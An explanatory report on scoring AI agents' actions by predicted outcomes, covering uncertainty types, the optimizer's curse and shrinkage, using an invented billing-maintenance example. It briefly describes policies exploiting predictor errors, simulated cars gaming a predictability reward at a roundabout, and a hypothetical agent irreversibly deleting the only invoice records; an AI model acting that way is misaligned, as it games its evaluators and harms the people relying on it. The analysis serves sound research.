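# Does judging actions by their predicted outcomes favour actions that are easy to predict?

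## Scoring actions by their predicted outcomes

Model-based evaluation judges an AI system's proposed actions by forecasting their results instead of waiting for them. One model, the outcome predictor, estimates what each action would lead to, and a scoring rule turns the estimate into a number. Developers use that number to pick the system's next action, or to train the system to propose better ones. The practice comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Since about 2025 it has spread quickly among agents built on language models, which browse the web, operate computers or write and test code over many steps.

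The results of some actions are much easier to forecast than those of others. If scoring actions by their predicted outcomes favours the predictable ones, a system that depends on the scores will drift toward familiar behaviour, whether or not anyone wanted that. This drift might be welcome to people who worry about accidents but not to those who hope AI will make new discoveries.

### The predictor and the scorer

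The vocabulary is that of reinforcement learning. A state s is the situation the system faces, or at least what it can observe of that situation. An action a is something it can do there. A policy is the rule or trained model that chooses actions, usually by giving each one a probability. After an action the environment moves to a new state and may pay out a reward, a number that the designers use to track success. The return is the total reward over a whole run. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, write a policy's expected return as

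J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where π is the policy, E is the average over the ways a run could go, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the return to expect from that state onward. In many tasks for language-model agents the only reward is a 1 for success or a 0 for failure at the very end. Without discounting, the value of a state is then simply the probability that the policy will succeed from there.

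Model-based evaluation adds two things to the policy. When the policy proposes action a in state s, the outcome predictor gives a distribution p(o | s, a), which lists the outcomes o that might follow and their probabilities. A scorer then assigns each outcome a value u(o). The action's score is the average value under the predicted distribution:

score(s, a) = Σ p(o | s, a) × u(o), summed over the outcomes o.

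Researchers often call the predictor a world model when it forecasts future states, such as the next web page.

As a running example, take a maintenance agent that looks after a company's billing software, which crashes every few weeks. The agent can apply a patch of a kind that engineers have applied hundreds of times. Or it can rewrite the faulty component, which hardly anyone has tried. Suppose the true probabilities are these (all the numbers are invented):

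| Outcome | Value u(o) | Probability after patch | Probability after rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes stop for good | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Crashes become rarer | 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Billing stops working | 0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A predictor with exactly these probabilities gives the patch a score of 0.61 and the rewrite 0.72. The rewrite wins despite its one-in-five chance of breaking the software, because the score depends only on the average, not on how widely the results vary. A company that particularly wants to avoid a billing failure can express that through u. If the failure is worth −1 instead of 0, the patch scores higher, with 0.56 against the rewrite's 0.52.

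Working systems often score an action without averaging over all its possible outcomes. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the predictor writes out one predicted observation, and the scorer values that. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model predicts the median gain from a proposed experiment. If the maintenance agent used the single likeliest outcome or the median, the rewrite would score 1.0 and the patch 0.6, and the chance of failure would not affect the comparison. The same methods would give a score of zero to an action with a 40% chance of a superb result and a 60% chance of nothing. These shortcuts can therefore help or hurt a risky action even if the predictor is accurate.

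### Two other ways to rate an action

The simplest alternative is to carry out the action and observe the result. This removes the predictor's errors, but the result of a single trial can still depend on luck.

The other alternative is a reward model that takes in the situation and the proposed action and outputs a rating, without a forecast. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two designs for agents that operate phone apps. One evaluator receives the goal, the current screen, the action and a predicted next screen, while the other receives all of these except the predicted screen. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast for code repair, which is close to the maintenance agent's job. Many existing systems ask a language model whether a fix is right and compute a score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". SWE-World's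 evaluator writes a predicted test report for the fix, then gives a verdict of 1 if every required test passes and 0 otherwise. In the notation above, the report is o and the verdict is u(o).

Predicting an action's outcome can add little to the evaluation. Tang and colleagues trained both of their evaluators on the same examples of correct actions and measured how reliably each ranked correct actions above incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the predicted screens changed the result by less than 0.001. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the judge real screenshots of the future, which are at least as accurate as any prediction. When the agents also had a tutorial for the task, one mid-sized model succeeded on 57.4% of tasks without look-ahead and on 57.5% to 58.0% with it. The judge limited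 the benefit because it often failed to recognise from a screen whether the task was complete. Look-ahead did help agents that had no tutorial.

These results make it harder to attribute an agent's bias toward familiar actions to prediction. If the scorer mostly determines which actions the agent chooses, the bias could come from the examples used to train the scorer, and a reward model with no predictor could have the same bias.

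### Choosing with the score, and training on it

A developer can use the score while the agent is running, without changing its policy. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) describes a typical loop. A language model proposes several candidate actions, and the predictor forecasts the next observation for each one separately. The same language model then rates each forecast in a fresh call, and the agent executes the candidate whose forecast rates highest. If any forecast is unusable, the agent takes its own first choice. In their survey of such systems, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this pattern "propose–simulate–score". Some versions forecast several steps ahead before scoring.

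In training, the score replaces the reward. The policy proposes actions, and the learning algorithm makes high-scoring ones more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. After many rounds, the policy tends to choose actions that would score highly, and it can do so without the predictor.

Gao and colleagues used one predictor and one critic, a model that estimates the value of a state, for both selection and training in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. For selection, the policy offered four candidate actions at each step. The agent won 56.9% of 274 games when it took the majority choice among the four, 66.4% when it chose by predicted outcomes, and 70.4% when it chose by real outcomes, obtained by trying each action in a copy of the game. For training, they labelled the candidate preferred on predicted outcomes at 8,042 decision points in new games and updated the policy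 on those labels, with no reward from the game. The policy's success rate when acting alone rose from 57.1% to 65.3%. Training on majority-vote labels from the same data gave 56.9%, so the improvement came from the predicted consequences and their values, not from the extra practice. These results are more encouraging for forecasting than those with phone and computer agents, though the game is far simpler than a working computer.

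In selection, a mistaken preference can only affect the choice among the few actions that the policy already offers. Training on the same preference changes what the policy offers, over thousands of updates. A modest preference for patches might decide a close call in selection, but in training it might produce an agent that no longer proposes rewrites.

### Why developers use predictors

Real trials can be slow, costly or impossible to reverse. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate the cost of training an AI to propose improvements to other AI models. A standard set-up with 100 updates, 32 starting points per update and 8 proposals for each needs 25,600 trials. At about 45 hours on a graphics processor per trial, that is 1,152,000 processor-hours, or more than $16 million. They replaced most of the trials with predicted gains. In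 *R-WoM*, Mei, Guo and colleagues (2025) explain that computer-use agents look ahead because many actions on a real computer are hard or impossible to undo. Jiang and Xie point to medicine and education, where a learning system's early mistakes would affect patients or students.

Language models have become the usual predictors for agents that work through text. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained one on more than ten million recorded interactions to simulate seven kinds of environment, including web browsers, desktop systems, command-line terminals and search engines. In an Excel task from *Computer-Using World Model* (2026), the predictor simulated the result of each candidate click, and the agent found the right command without trying any of them on the actual workbook. Research agents use predictors to decide which experiments to run. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in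 *MLE-World*, trained a small language model to predict what a machine-learning program would print, including its error messages and final score. Its predictions matched the real output for 77.9% of 1,700 unseen programs, compared with 41.1% for the best of the larger models without that training. Wang and colleagues found that adding records of past experiments from the same research setting to the prompt raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured gains from 0.506 to 0.774 on average, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

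Longer forecasts are harder. In tests by Mei and colleagues, models from 2024 and early 2025 picked the correct next screen or page from two options 77% to 86% of the time. When the same models had to plan a whole procedure, 50% to 65% of their plans agreed with the reference instructions.

### Learning from a fixed record

A predictor often learns from a log of what people or earlier systems did. Offline reinforcement learning is the extreme case, because the policy must also come from a fixed record of past behaviour, with no new trials. The record's data support is the set of situations and actions it covers. If the maintenance agent's log holds 400 patches and three rewrites, the patch is well inside the data support and the rewrite is at its edge.

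Jiang and Xie specify the coverage that is needed. One classic method estimates a new policy's return from recorded runs by giving more weight to those that the new policy would have been likelier to produce. It works only if the old policy had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take, and the amount of data it needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the new policy is up to ten times as likely as the old one to take some action, their bound for a three-step task rises by a factor of a thousand. Other methods avoid this exponential growth by using the fact that many paths pass through the same states, but they still need data that covers the states and actions in question. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the gap between the new policy and the one that produced the data as the field's central difficulty. It discusses two kinds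 of remedy: keeping the new policy close to the data, or estimating how uncertain the model is and acting on the estimate.

Developers commonly get such an estimate from an ensemble. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) explains that the developer trains several predictors that differ only in their random starting values and the order in which they receive the data, then uses the spread of their predictions to measure their uncertainty. Where data are plentiful, the predictors give nearly the same answer. Where data are thin, the random differences in training have more effect and the answers vary more. For example, five predictors might put the patch between 0.60 and 0.62 and the rewrite anywhere from 0.40 to 0.95. The survey *World Models* (2026) therefore treats high disagreement as a sign that a model is extrapolating beyond its data.

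However, disagreement is only a proxy for error, and it can fail where a developer most needs it. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that, in one family of five predictors, the rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.678 in the kinds of situation a policy working on the task would produce, but only 0.027 in situations that arose from random behaviour. Predictors trained on the same log can also agree because they all make the same mistake.

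### Why the answer is not obvious

With the true probabilities, the score has no bias toward the patch. The difficulty begins with a learned predictor that has seen hundreds of patches and three rewrites. Does scoring actions by their predicted outcomes then favour the actions that are easy to predict? ("Easy to predict" itself has several meanings, and the answer changes with them.)

Judging actions by their predicted outcomes seems likely to favour actions that are easy to predict, because an action gets no credit for benefits that the predictor misses. Gao and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. Their predictor was exactly right for 99.7% of observations that followed from what the agent had already seen, but for only 26% of those that revealed something new, such as the contents of a closed cabinet. The new information mattered, since selection by the real outcomes fell from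 70.4% to 59.1% when they deleted newly revealed objects from those outcomes. Selection by the predictor's imperfect guesses still reached 66.4%, so even a rough idea of what a cabinet might hold helped. Ko and colleagues warn of the same danger in research agents, where picking the best predicted score can discard a good program that the predictor underestimates. If the maintenance agent's predictor gives the rewrite 0.50 instead of 0.72, the agent applies the patch and never runs the rewrite, so it collects no evidence that the estimate was too low.

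But with three examples, the predictor could just as well overrate the rewrite. If it scores the rewrite at 0.90, the agent prefers this unfamiliar action by a wider margin than is justified. Lin and colleagues expect such errors to grow in training, since a policy that learns from predicted gains may shift toward proposals that the predictor overrates (model exploitation). Designers can counter this by subtracting points for uncertainty, a strategy known as pessimism, which deliberately restores a preference for the patch.

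So a lack of data does not by itself determine whether the score will be biased for or against an action. No study appears to have tested the whole question directly in language-model agents. The evidence consists of proofs about simpler settings and measurements of separate parts of the process, and applying it to an agent deciding whether to rewrite the billing software requires some inference.

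## What it means for a consequence to be easy to predict

"Easy to predict" can mean four things. An action has low outcome noise if the best possible model would leave little uncertainty about its result. It has low model uncertainty if the predictor has enough data to determine what the action does. It has low model error if the forecast is close to what actually happens, whether or not the predictor expresses any uncertainty. It is legible to a particular overseer if that person can understand why it should lead to a good result. Machine-learning papers usually call outcome noise aleatoric uncertainty and model uncertainty epistemic uncertainty.

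A routine patch to the billing software probably has all four properties, which is why people seldom need to distinguish them. Four other cases separate them:

| Case | Outcome noise | Model uncertainty | Model error | Legible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bet on a fair coin | High | Low | Low | Yes |
| A deterministic machine that nobody has tried | None | High | Unknown | Perhaps |
| A forecast from plentiful but misleading records | Low | Low | High | Yes |
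| A winning chess move that experts cannot explain | None | None | None | No |

### Chance, missing data, mistakes and understanding

Records of another thousand tosses of a fair coin would not help anyone call the next one, although the toss obeys ordinary mechanics. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports that 50.8% of 350,757 flips by 48 people landed on the side that had faced up at the start. Individual rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. A bettor who sees the starting side therefore has a small advantage, and one who could measure the thumb's force and the coin's spin would have a large one. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from the same example that the distinction between noise and missing knowledge makes sense only within a chosen model. Outcome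 noise therefore has to mean the variation that even the best predictor with the same information could not predict.

A machine that does exactly the same thing every time someone pulls its lever can still be hard to predict if nobody has pulled it yet. It has no outcome noise, but a predictor trained on other machines can only guess what it will do. An engineer who has read the plans may still understand well why it should work. One pull would show what it does, whereas a million more records of other machines might not. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that this can happen by constructing a case in which the predictor remains evenly split between two answers however much data of the usual kind it receives, although a single observation of another kind would give the answer. A maintenance agent that only ever applies patches is in a similar position, however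 long its log grows.

Plentiful data can also mislead. Suppose the software that logs crashes switches off at night, and the patch merely moves the crashes from day to night. All 400 records then show a successful repair. Predictors trained on the log will agree with each other, and an engineer who trusts the log will find their forecast easy to understand, but it will be wrong. A forecast can also fail because the predictor's list of possible outcomes omits the true one. For example, the rewrite might make the system send every invoice twice, which is not among the three outcomes in the earlier table. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) treats doubt about whether a model has the right variables and categories as a third kind of uncertainty, called ontological, alongside the usual two.

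Even a perfect forecast of 50% for a fair coin will miss every individual toss, so not all of a forecast's loss is model error. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) isolates model error by subtracting the loss that a perfect forecast would also incur. For example, a predictor might give a fair coin a 90% chance of heads. If heads counts as 1, tails counts as 0, and loss is squared error, the predictor's own probabilities imply an average loss of 0.09. The real average is 0.41, of which 0.25 comes from chance and 0.16 is model error. Because the predictor is wrong, its stated uncertainty of 0.09 is lower than the 0.25 that a correct forecast would state.

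Researchers can measure how closely a model's stated uncertainty tracks its error. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained ensembles on recorded movements of simulated robots and tested them on movements produced by other policies. The rank correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and its actual error was 0.82 for one robot and 0.79 for another. Uncertainty tracked error more closely than it tracked distance from the training data, and the ensembles sometimes had low uncertainty about situations far from that data. A model may therefore generalise correctly to an unfamiliar action and predict its outcome well.

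The winning chess move differs from the other cases because the only difficulty is in a human understanding it. For positions with only a few pieces left, computers have worked through every possible continuation, so they can establish that a move wins against any defence even if no grandmaster can explain its purpose. Arguments about oversight often cite a different baffling move, move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, but nobody had proved that move to be winning. A better outcome predictor would not help a grandmaster who already believes the forecast and wants to know why the move wins.

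### Splitting the variance

When the outcome is a number, the mathematics can separate noise from model uncertainty. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use the law of total variance:

Var(o) = average within-model variance + variance of the models' means

The within-model variance is how much results would vary if a given model were correct, so its average across models estimates the outcome noise. The variance of the means is how much the predicted average result differs between models, and it estimates the model uncertainty.

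Suppose two equally credible models forecast how many times the billing software will crash next year. One predicts a mean of 2 and the other a mean of 8, each with a variance of 1. The average within-model variance is 1. The overall mean is 5. Each model's mean is 3 away from it, so the variance of the means is 3² = 9. The total variance is 1 + 9 = 10.

Now suppose that both models predict a mean of 5 with a variance of 10. The total variance is again 10, but all of it is noise. In the original case, it would be worth finding out which model is right. Here the models make the same prediction, and if they are correct, no amount of study will make the number of crashes less uncertain.

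A developer who sees only the total cannot tell these situations apart. The ensemble variance that Lu and colleagues tested is this total. It is computed by adding each model's variance to the square of its mean, averaging the results and subtracting the square of the overall mean. For the means of 2 and 8, that gives (5 + 65)/2 − 25 = 10. A developer who subtracts this total from an action's score to discourage guesses also penalises actions that are well understood but noisy.

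Other researchers use only the disagreement between the models' mean predictions. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, tried this on a gambling problem with two options. The training data thoroughly covered one option, which paid out half the time, and contained no trials of the other. The models disagreed roughly ten times as much on the untried option, even though the outcome of the familiar one was random.

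The distinction matters most to someone deciding what to investigate next. In one test of a related distinction, Depeweg and colleagues sampled 750 points from a curve whose noise was strongest in the middle, where data were plentiful. The part of the uncertainty due to the model was highest in the gaps between clusters of data, where new measurements would improve the model most, but the total uncertainty did not identify those gaps.

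On harder problems the split is less clear, partly because noise slows learning. If each result has variance σ², the average of n independent results has variance σ²/n. With the invented probabilities from the maintenance example, the variance in value is about 0.034 for a patch and 0.154 for a rewrite. After three trials of each, the standard error of the average would be 0.11 for the patch and 0.23 for the rewrite. The agent would therefore have a less precise estimate for the rewrite even with equal data, and its actual log has 400 patches.

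Estimates of noise and model uncertainty also tend to rise and fall together. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) reviews tests of many methods in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.8 and 0.999. The noise estimates were about as good at recognising unfamiliar inputs as the model-uncertainty estimates, which are meant for that task. A system's separate estimates of noise and model uncertainty may therefore measure much the same thing in practice.

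Researchers disagree about what model uncertainty is. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one in which an event is certain to happen and one in which it is certain not to. Model uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it means how many models remain. A third definition, distance from the training data, could give almost any answer. Disagreement seems the most useful definition for choosing between actions, because the two remaining models would lead to opposite choices.

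### Predicting the score

An evaluator needs to predict only the parts of an outcome that it scores. When a strong chess program plays a beginner, nobody can forecast the sequence of moves, but the program will almost certainly win. If the evaluator scores only who wins, the score of the program's opening move is very predictable, even though everything else about the outcome is very unpredictable.

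An outcome can also be easy to predict when its score is not. Suppose a backup is forecast to finish at 6:00 in the morning, give or take a minute, and the scorer gives 1 if it finishes by 6:00 and 0 otherwise. The forecast is excellent, but the score is close to a coin toss.

Bickford Smith and colleagues give a general definition of uncertainty, based on the decision someone has to make and the loss that would follow from each choice. Uncertainty is the expected loss of the best choice under current beliefs. If the task is to estimate a number and the loss is squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. A different loss gives a different measure, so two evaluators with the same forecast can face different amounts of uncertainty.

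This narrows the original worry about model-based evaluation to unpredictability in the outcomes that affect the score. A software rewrite might change thousands of details that no predictor could get right, but none of them need lower its score if the score depends only on crashes and billing failures. However, a score that depends on so few outcomes also gives no weight to other damage, even if the predictor forecasts it accurately.

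The separation is imperfect in many current systems because the predictor generates a whole screen or test report, which the scorer then reads. A mistake in an irrelevant detail can still change the score.

### Predictable agents

An agent's behaviour can be hard to predict even if the result of each of its actions is certain. A maintenance agent might toss a coin every week to decide which of two identical servers will handle billing. Nobody can predict which server it will choose, but anyone who knows the choice knows exactly what will follow.

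Information theory has a measure for this. The entropy of a set of possible outcomes with probabilities p is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

in bits. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and 1 for a fair coin. In the maintenance example, the patch's three outcomes have an entropy of 0.75 bits and the rewrite's have 1.37. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, apply the same idea to an agent's whole course of behaviour. Its entropy rate is

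h = lim H(X₀, X₁, …, X_T) / T, as T grows without limit,

where X₀, X₁ and so on are the states the agent passes through. This is the average amount of new uncertainty at each step, for an observer who knows how the agent behaves and has watched it so far. The coin-tossing agent has an entropy rate of 1 bit a week. An agent that strictly alternates between the servers has a rate of 0, although it uses each of them half the time.

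The entropy rate combines two sources of unpredictability: the agent's choices and the environment's response. An agent that placed the same bet on a fair coin every week would also score 1 bit, all of it from the coin. To isolate the environment's part, Jarne Ornia and colleagues calculate the entropy of the next state given the current state and the action. By that measure, the server-switching agent scores 0 and the gambling agent still scores 1. The two measures are equal if the agent never randomises its choices.

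Model-based evaluation resembles the second measure, since the predictor receives the proposed action as an input. The agent's low probability of proposing an action therefore doesn't make the outcome one step ahead harder to predict. Over several steps, however, the result also depends on what the agent does next, so an erratic policy makes its consequences harder to predict. Developers can directly reward a low entropy rate during training, but ordinary scoring by predicted outcomes does not include this reward.

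### Legible and predictable motion

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argue that predictability and legibility are fundamentally different properties that often conflict. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can quickly and confidently work it out from the motion.

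One example is a robot reaching for one of two objects that stand close together. The predictable movement goes straight to the target, but for much of the way it could be heading for either object. A legible movement curves away from the wrong object, which makes the target obvious early on, but the route is longer and odder than people would expect.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, express both properties mathematically. They give each path a cost C that represents the observer's idea of inefficiency, such as its length. A path's predictability is exp(−C), so the most efficient path is the most predictable. For legibility, they calculate the probability of each goal given the part of the path seen so far:

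P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

A motion is more legible the sooner the correct goal becomes highly probable. Both calculations depend on C, and therefore on what a particular observer expects.

Legibility and predictability conflicted in experiments as well as in theory, when inexperienced observers watched a simulated dot, a two-armed robot and a person. Some departure from the expected path helped people identify the goal, but when the robot exaggerated too much, they became confused and less confident about what it was doing. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how far a legible path could stray from the predictable one.

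Legibility in this sense is about what the robot is trying to do, but an overseer judging a proposed action also needs to understand why it should work. An engineer may see at once that the maintenance agent is trying to stop the crashes and still have no idea why its rewrite would do so. Even so, the experiments are evidence against the assumption that the most familiar action is the easiest to understand. A maintenance agent might run a test that it does not strictly need, just to show the engineers which fault it has found. This unusual step would make the repair easier to follow.

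### Predictable and harmful

An action can have all of these properties and still be unsafe. Suppose the maintenance agent frees disk space by permanently deleting the only copy of last year's invoices. The result is certain, the predictor has data on thousands of deletions, its forecast is correct, and any overseer can understand why deleting files frees space. The action is still harmful, irreversible and high-impact.

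Conversely, an action can be hard to predict and do little harm. If the agent tries the rewrite on a disposable copy of the software, with no connection to real customers, the result may be very uncertain. But even if the forecast is badly wrong and nobody can understand the code, billing will continue as before and the engineers can throw the copy away.

Noise has no fixed relation to the stakes either. Bartoš and colleagues mention that a coin toss decided who got the last seat on the plane whose crash killed the rock star Buddy Holly in 1959. A coin toss to decide who pays for lunch is just as random. Entropy is also a limited measure of danger, because it depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on how bad they are. It stays the same if the chances of a minor fault and a disaster are swapped.

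Jarne Ornia and colleagues trained simulated cars to behave more predictably. On a motorway, the cars slowed down and stopped overtaking, which looks like caution. At a roundabout, the main source of unpredictability was the roundabout itself, and the cars learned to drive through it at a constant high speed.

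## Picking the highest estimate when some estimates are noisier

Suppose a predictor has finished training and the scores include no penalty for uncertainty. The agent has many actions of two kinds, predictable and unpredictable, which are equally good on average. The predictor's estimate of an action's average value tends to be close for predictable actions and far off for unpredictable ones. If the agent always takes the actions with the highest estimates, which kind will it take more often?

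The predictor underrates unpredictable actions as often as it overrates them, so its errors would cancel if the agent chose at random. But the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, so it often takes overrated actions and rarely takes underrated ones, which seldom reach the top of the ranking.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options all have a true value of 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the chooser expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With 30 options, the disappointment grows to about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage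 quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007), when the true values of the three options are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are 2 apart, the figures are 0.21 and 92%.

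If all the estimates are equally noisy, the curse makes the chooser too optimistic without favouring any kind of option. Unequal noise can favour options with noisier estimates. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives an extreme case from auctions. Ten bidders estimate the value of the same item, and one estimates it perfectly. If everyone bids their estimate, that bidder wins only when the other nine all estimate too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. An action with a perfect forecast would be chosen just as rarely over nine equally good actions with noisy forecasts.

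The errors can come from a trained model as well as from noisy measurements. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the same problem when a developer trains a model to approximate the true objective and then optimises against the model. Training a policy on the estimates can worsen the winner's curse, but the curse occurs even when an agent makes one choice from a fixed list.

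### A calculation with two groups

Suppose the true values of predictable and unpredictable actions both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictor's errors are independent of the true values and average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for predictable actions and 2 for unpredictable ones.

The variance of an estimate is the variance of the true values plus that of the errors, which is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 for predictable actions and 1 + 4 = 5 for unpredictable ones. The standard deviations are about 1.12 and 2.24, so an estimate of 2 is 1.79 standard deviations above average for a predictable action but only 0.89 for an unpredictable one. About 3.7% of predictable actions and 18.6% of unpredictable ones have estimates above 2, so an agent that takes every action above that threshold is about five times as likely to take a given unpredictable action as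 a given predictable one.

Most of those unpredictable actions pass only because random error raised their estimates. Their estimates average 3.22, but their true values average only 0.64. For the predictable actions that pass, the estimates average 2.45 and the true values 1.96.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the chooser expected beforehand (the prior). When everything is normally distributed, this amounts to shrinkage:

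expected true value = m + k × (estimate − m)

k = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

Here m is the average true value for that kind of action. The factor k is 1/1.25 = 0.8 for predictable actions and 1/5 = 0.2 for unpredictable ones. With m = 0, an estimate of 3 becomes 2.4 for a predictable action and 0.6 for an unpredictable one.

After shrinkage, about 13.2% of predictable actions score above 1, compared with 1.3% of unpredictable ones. A predictable action needs an original estimate above 1.25 to do so, and an unpredictable one needs an estimate above 5. Although the actions and the predictor are the same, shrinkage has reversed the preference, and predictable actions are now about ten times as likely to score above 1.

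The two comparisons use different cut-offs, so the agent also takes different numbers of actions. If there are equally many of each kind, the first rule takes 11.1% of all actions and the second 7.2%. Lowering the second cut-off to 0.8 makes the totals equal, and the preferences become mirror images:

| Rule for taking 11.1% of actions | Predictable actions taken | Unpredictable actions taken | Average true value of those taken |
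|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimates | 3.7% | 18.6% | 0.86 |
| Equal shares of each kind | 11.1% | 11.1% | 1.14 |
| Highest shrunk estimates | 18.6% | 3.7% | 1.24 |

Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, proved that the pattern holds generally for large groups with normally distributed values and errors. Their examples are hiring and college admissions, where a person may have less experience judging one group, or an algorithm may have less data about it. They call the difference in noise "implicit variance" because the selector is often unaware of it. When fewer than half the candidates can be selected, picking the highest raw estimates always takes a larger share of the noisier group than of the other, while the Bayesian-optimal rule, which picks the candidates with the highest expected quality given their estimates, always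 takes a smaller share.

They also proved that taking the same share of each group gives better results than selecting by raw estimates. In the example above, this method achieves about three-quarters of the possible improvement. It could be useful to a developer who knows which forecasts are noisier but not by how much.

In *The best cause will disappoint you* (February 2026), the blogger titotal simulated a version of the same problem in which a donor chooses among 15 well-understood charities and 15 speculative ones, with the same ratios of noise to true variation as above. Over 10,000 runs, the charity with the highest raw estimate was speculative 93% of the time. After shrinkage, the donor picked a well-understood charity 90% of the time. A donor who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as one who trusted the raw ranking, although both kinds of charity were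 equally effective on average.

Economists had studied the second rule decades earlier as a theory of discrimination in hiring. In 1972 Edmund Phelps proposed that employers who cannot observe an applicant's skill rely on both a test score and the average skill of the applicant's racial group. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, wrote the employer's prediction as (1 − γ) × group average + γ × score, where γ is the reliability of the test. This is the shrinkage formula with γ in place of k. Suppose the groups are equally skilled but the test is less reliable for one of them. Above-average scorers in that group get lower predictions than people in other groups with the same score, and below-average scorers get higher ones. These differences cancel if the employer hires everyone and pays them their predicted worth, but not if the employer hires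 only the applicants with the highest predictions. In Aigner and Cain's most extreme case, where the test is perfect for one group and worthless for the other, an employer who requires above-average predicted skill hires half of the first group and nobody from the second.

### When the assumptions fail

Equal average quality may be the least realistic assumption. A company's usual repairs have survived years of selection, but most new ideas for changing a working system may be bad. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let small language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, then tested every rewrite from some of the runs on 600 separate questions. The first rewrite often helped because the starting instruction was only one sentence long. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the instructions they would have replaced.

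If unpredictable actions are worse by 0.5 on average, 13.2% of them still get a raw estimate above 2, more than three times the rate for predictable actions. After shrinkage, even fewer of them would have estimates above the cut-off than when both kinds are equally good on average. If unpredictable actions are instead better by 0.5 on average and the evaluator knows it, the shrunk estimates of both kinds exceed 1 equally often.

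The spread of true values matters as much as the average. New approaches, for example, might include both the worst failures and the best discoveries. If the true values of unpredictable actions have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, their shrinkage factor rises from 0.2 to 0.5, and 24% of them have a shrunk estimate above 1. The calibrated rule then prefers unpredictable actions by nearly two to one. The preference reverses at a standard deviation of about 1.5. The rule's preference therefore depends on how much there is to gain from the best unpredictable actions, as well as on how hard they are to predict.

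The calculation also assumes that each action's error is independent, but a predictor that has seen only three rewrites of the billing software could easily be wrong about all rewrites in the same direction. Suppose all unpredictable actions share a single error, again with a standard deviation of 2. On average, 18.6% of these actions still score above 2 across all the predictors the developer might have trained, but the developer has only one. Half of them score above 2 if that predictor overrates the whole group by 2, compared with about 3 in 100,000 if it underrates the group by 2. In that case, the fivefold preference doesn't reliably predict what any particular agent will do.

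Using more predictors may not help much if they share biases. In Arbuzov's model, twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias only about as well as 1.1 independent judges. An ensemble trained on one log could have the same weakness. However, an error that affects every action equally, whether or not the action is predictable, does not change the ranking.

Both preferences reverse if the evaluator accepts more than half of the actions. If it rejects only actions with a raw estimate below −2, it rejects 18.6% of unpredictable actions and 3.7% of predictable ones. If it shrinks the estimates and rejects only actions below −1, it rejects 1.3% of unpredictable actions and 13.2% of predictable ones. This is because the predictor often misjudges unpredictable actions, so a bad estimate is weak evidence against them. A filter that blocks only the worst proposals can therefore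 have the opposite effect from a selector that looks for the best. Neither rule favours either kind when the evaluator accepts exactly half of the actions, or when it chooses between one predictable and one unpredictable action with the same expected value beforehand, since each then has the higher estimate half the time.

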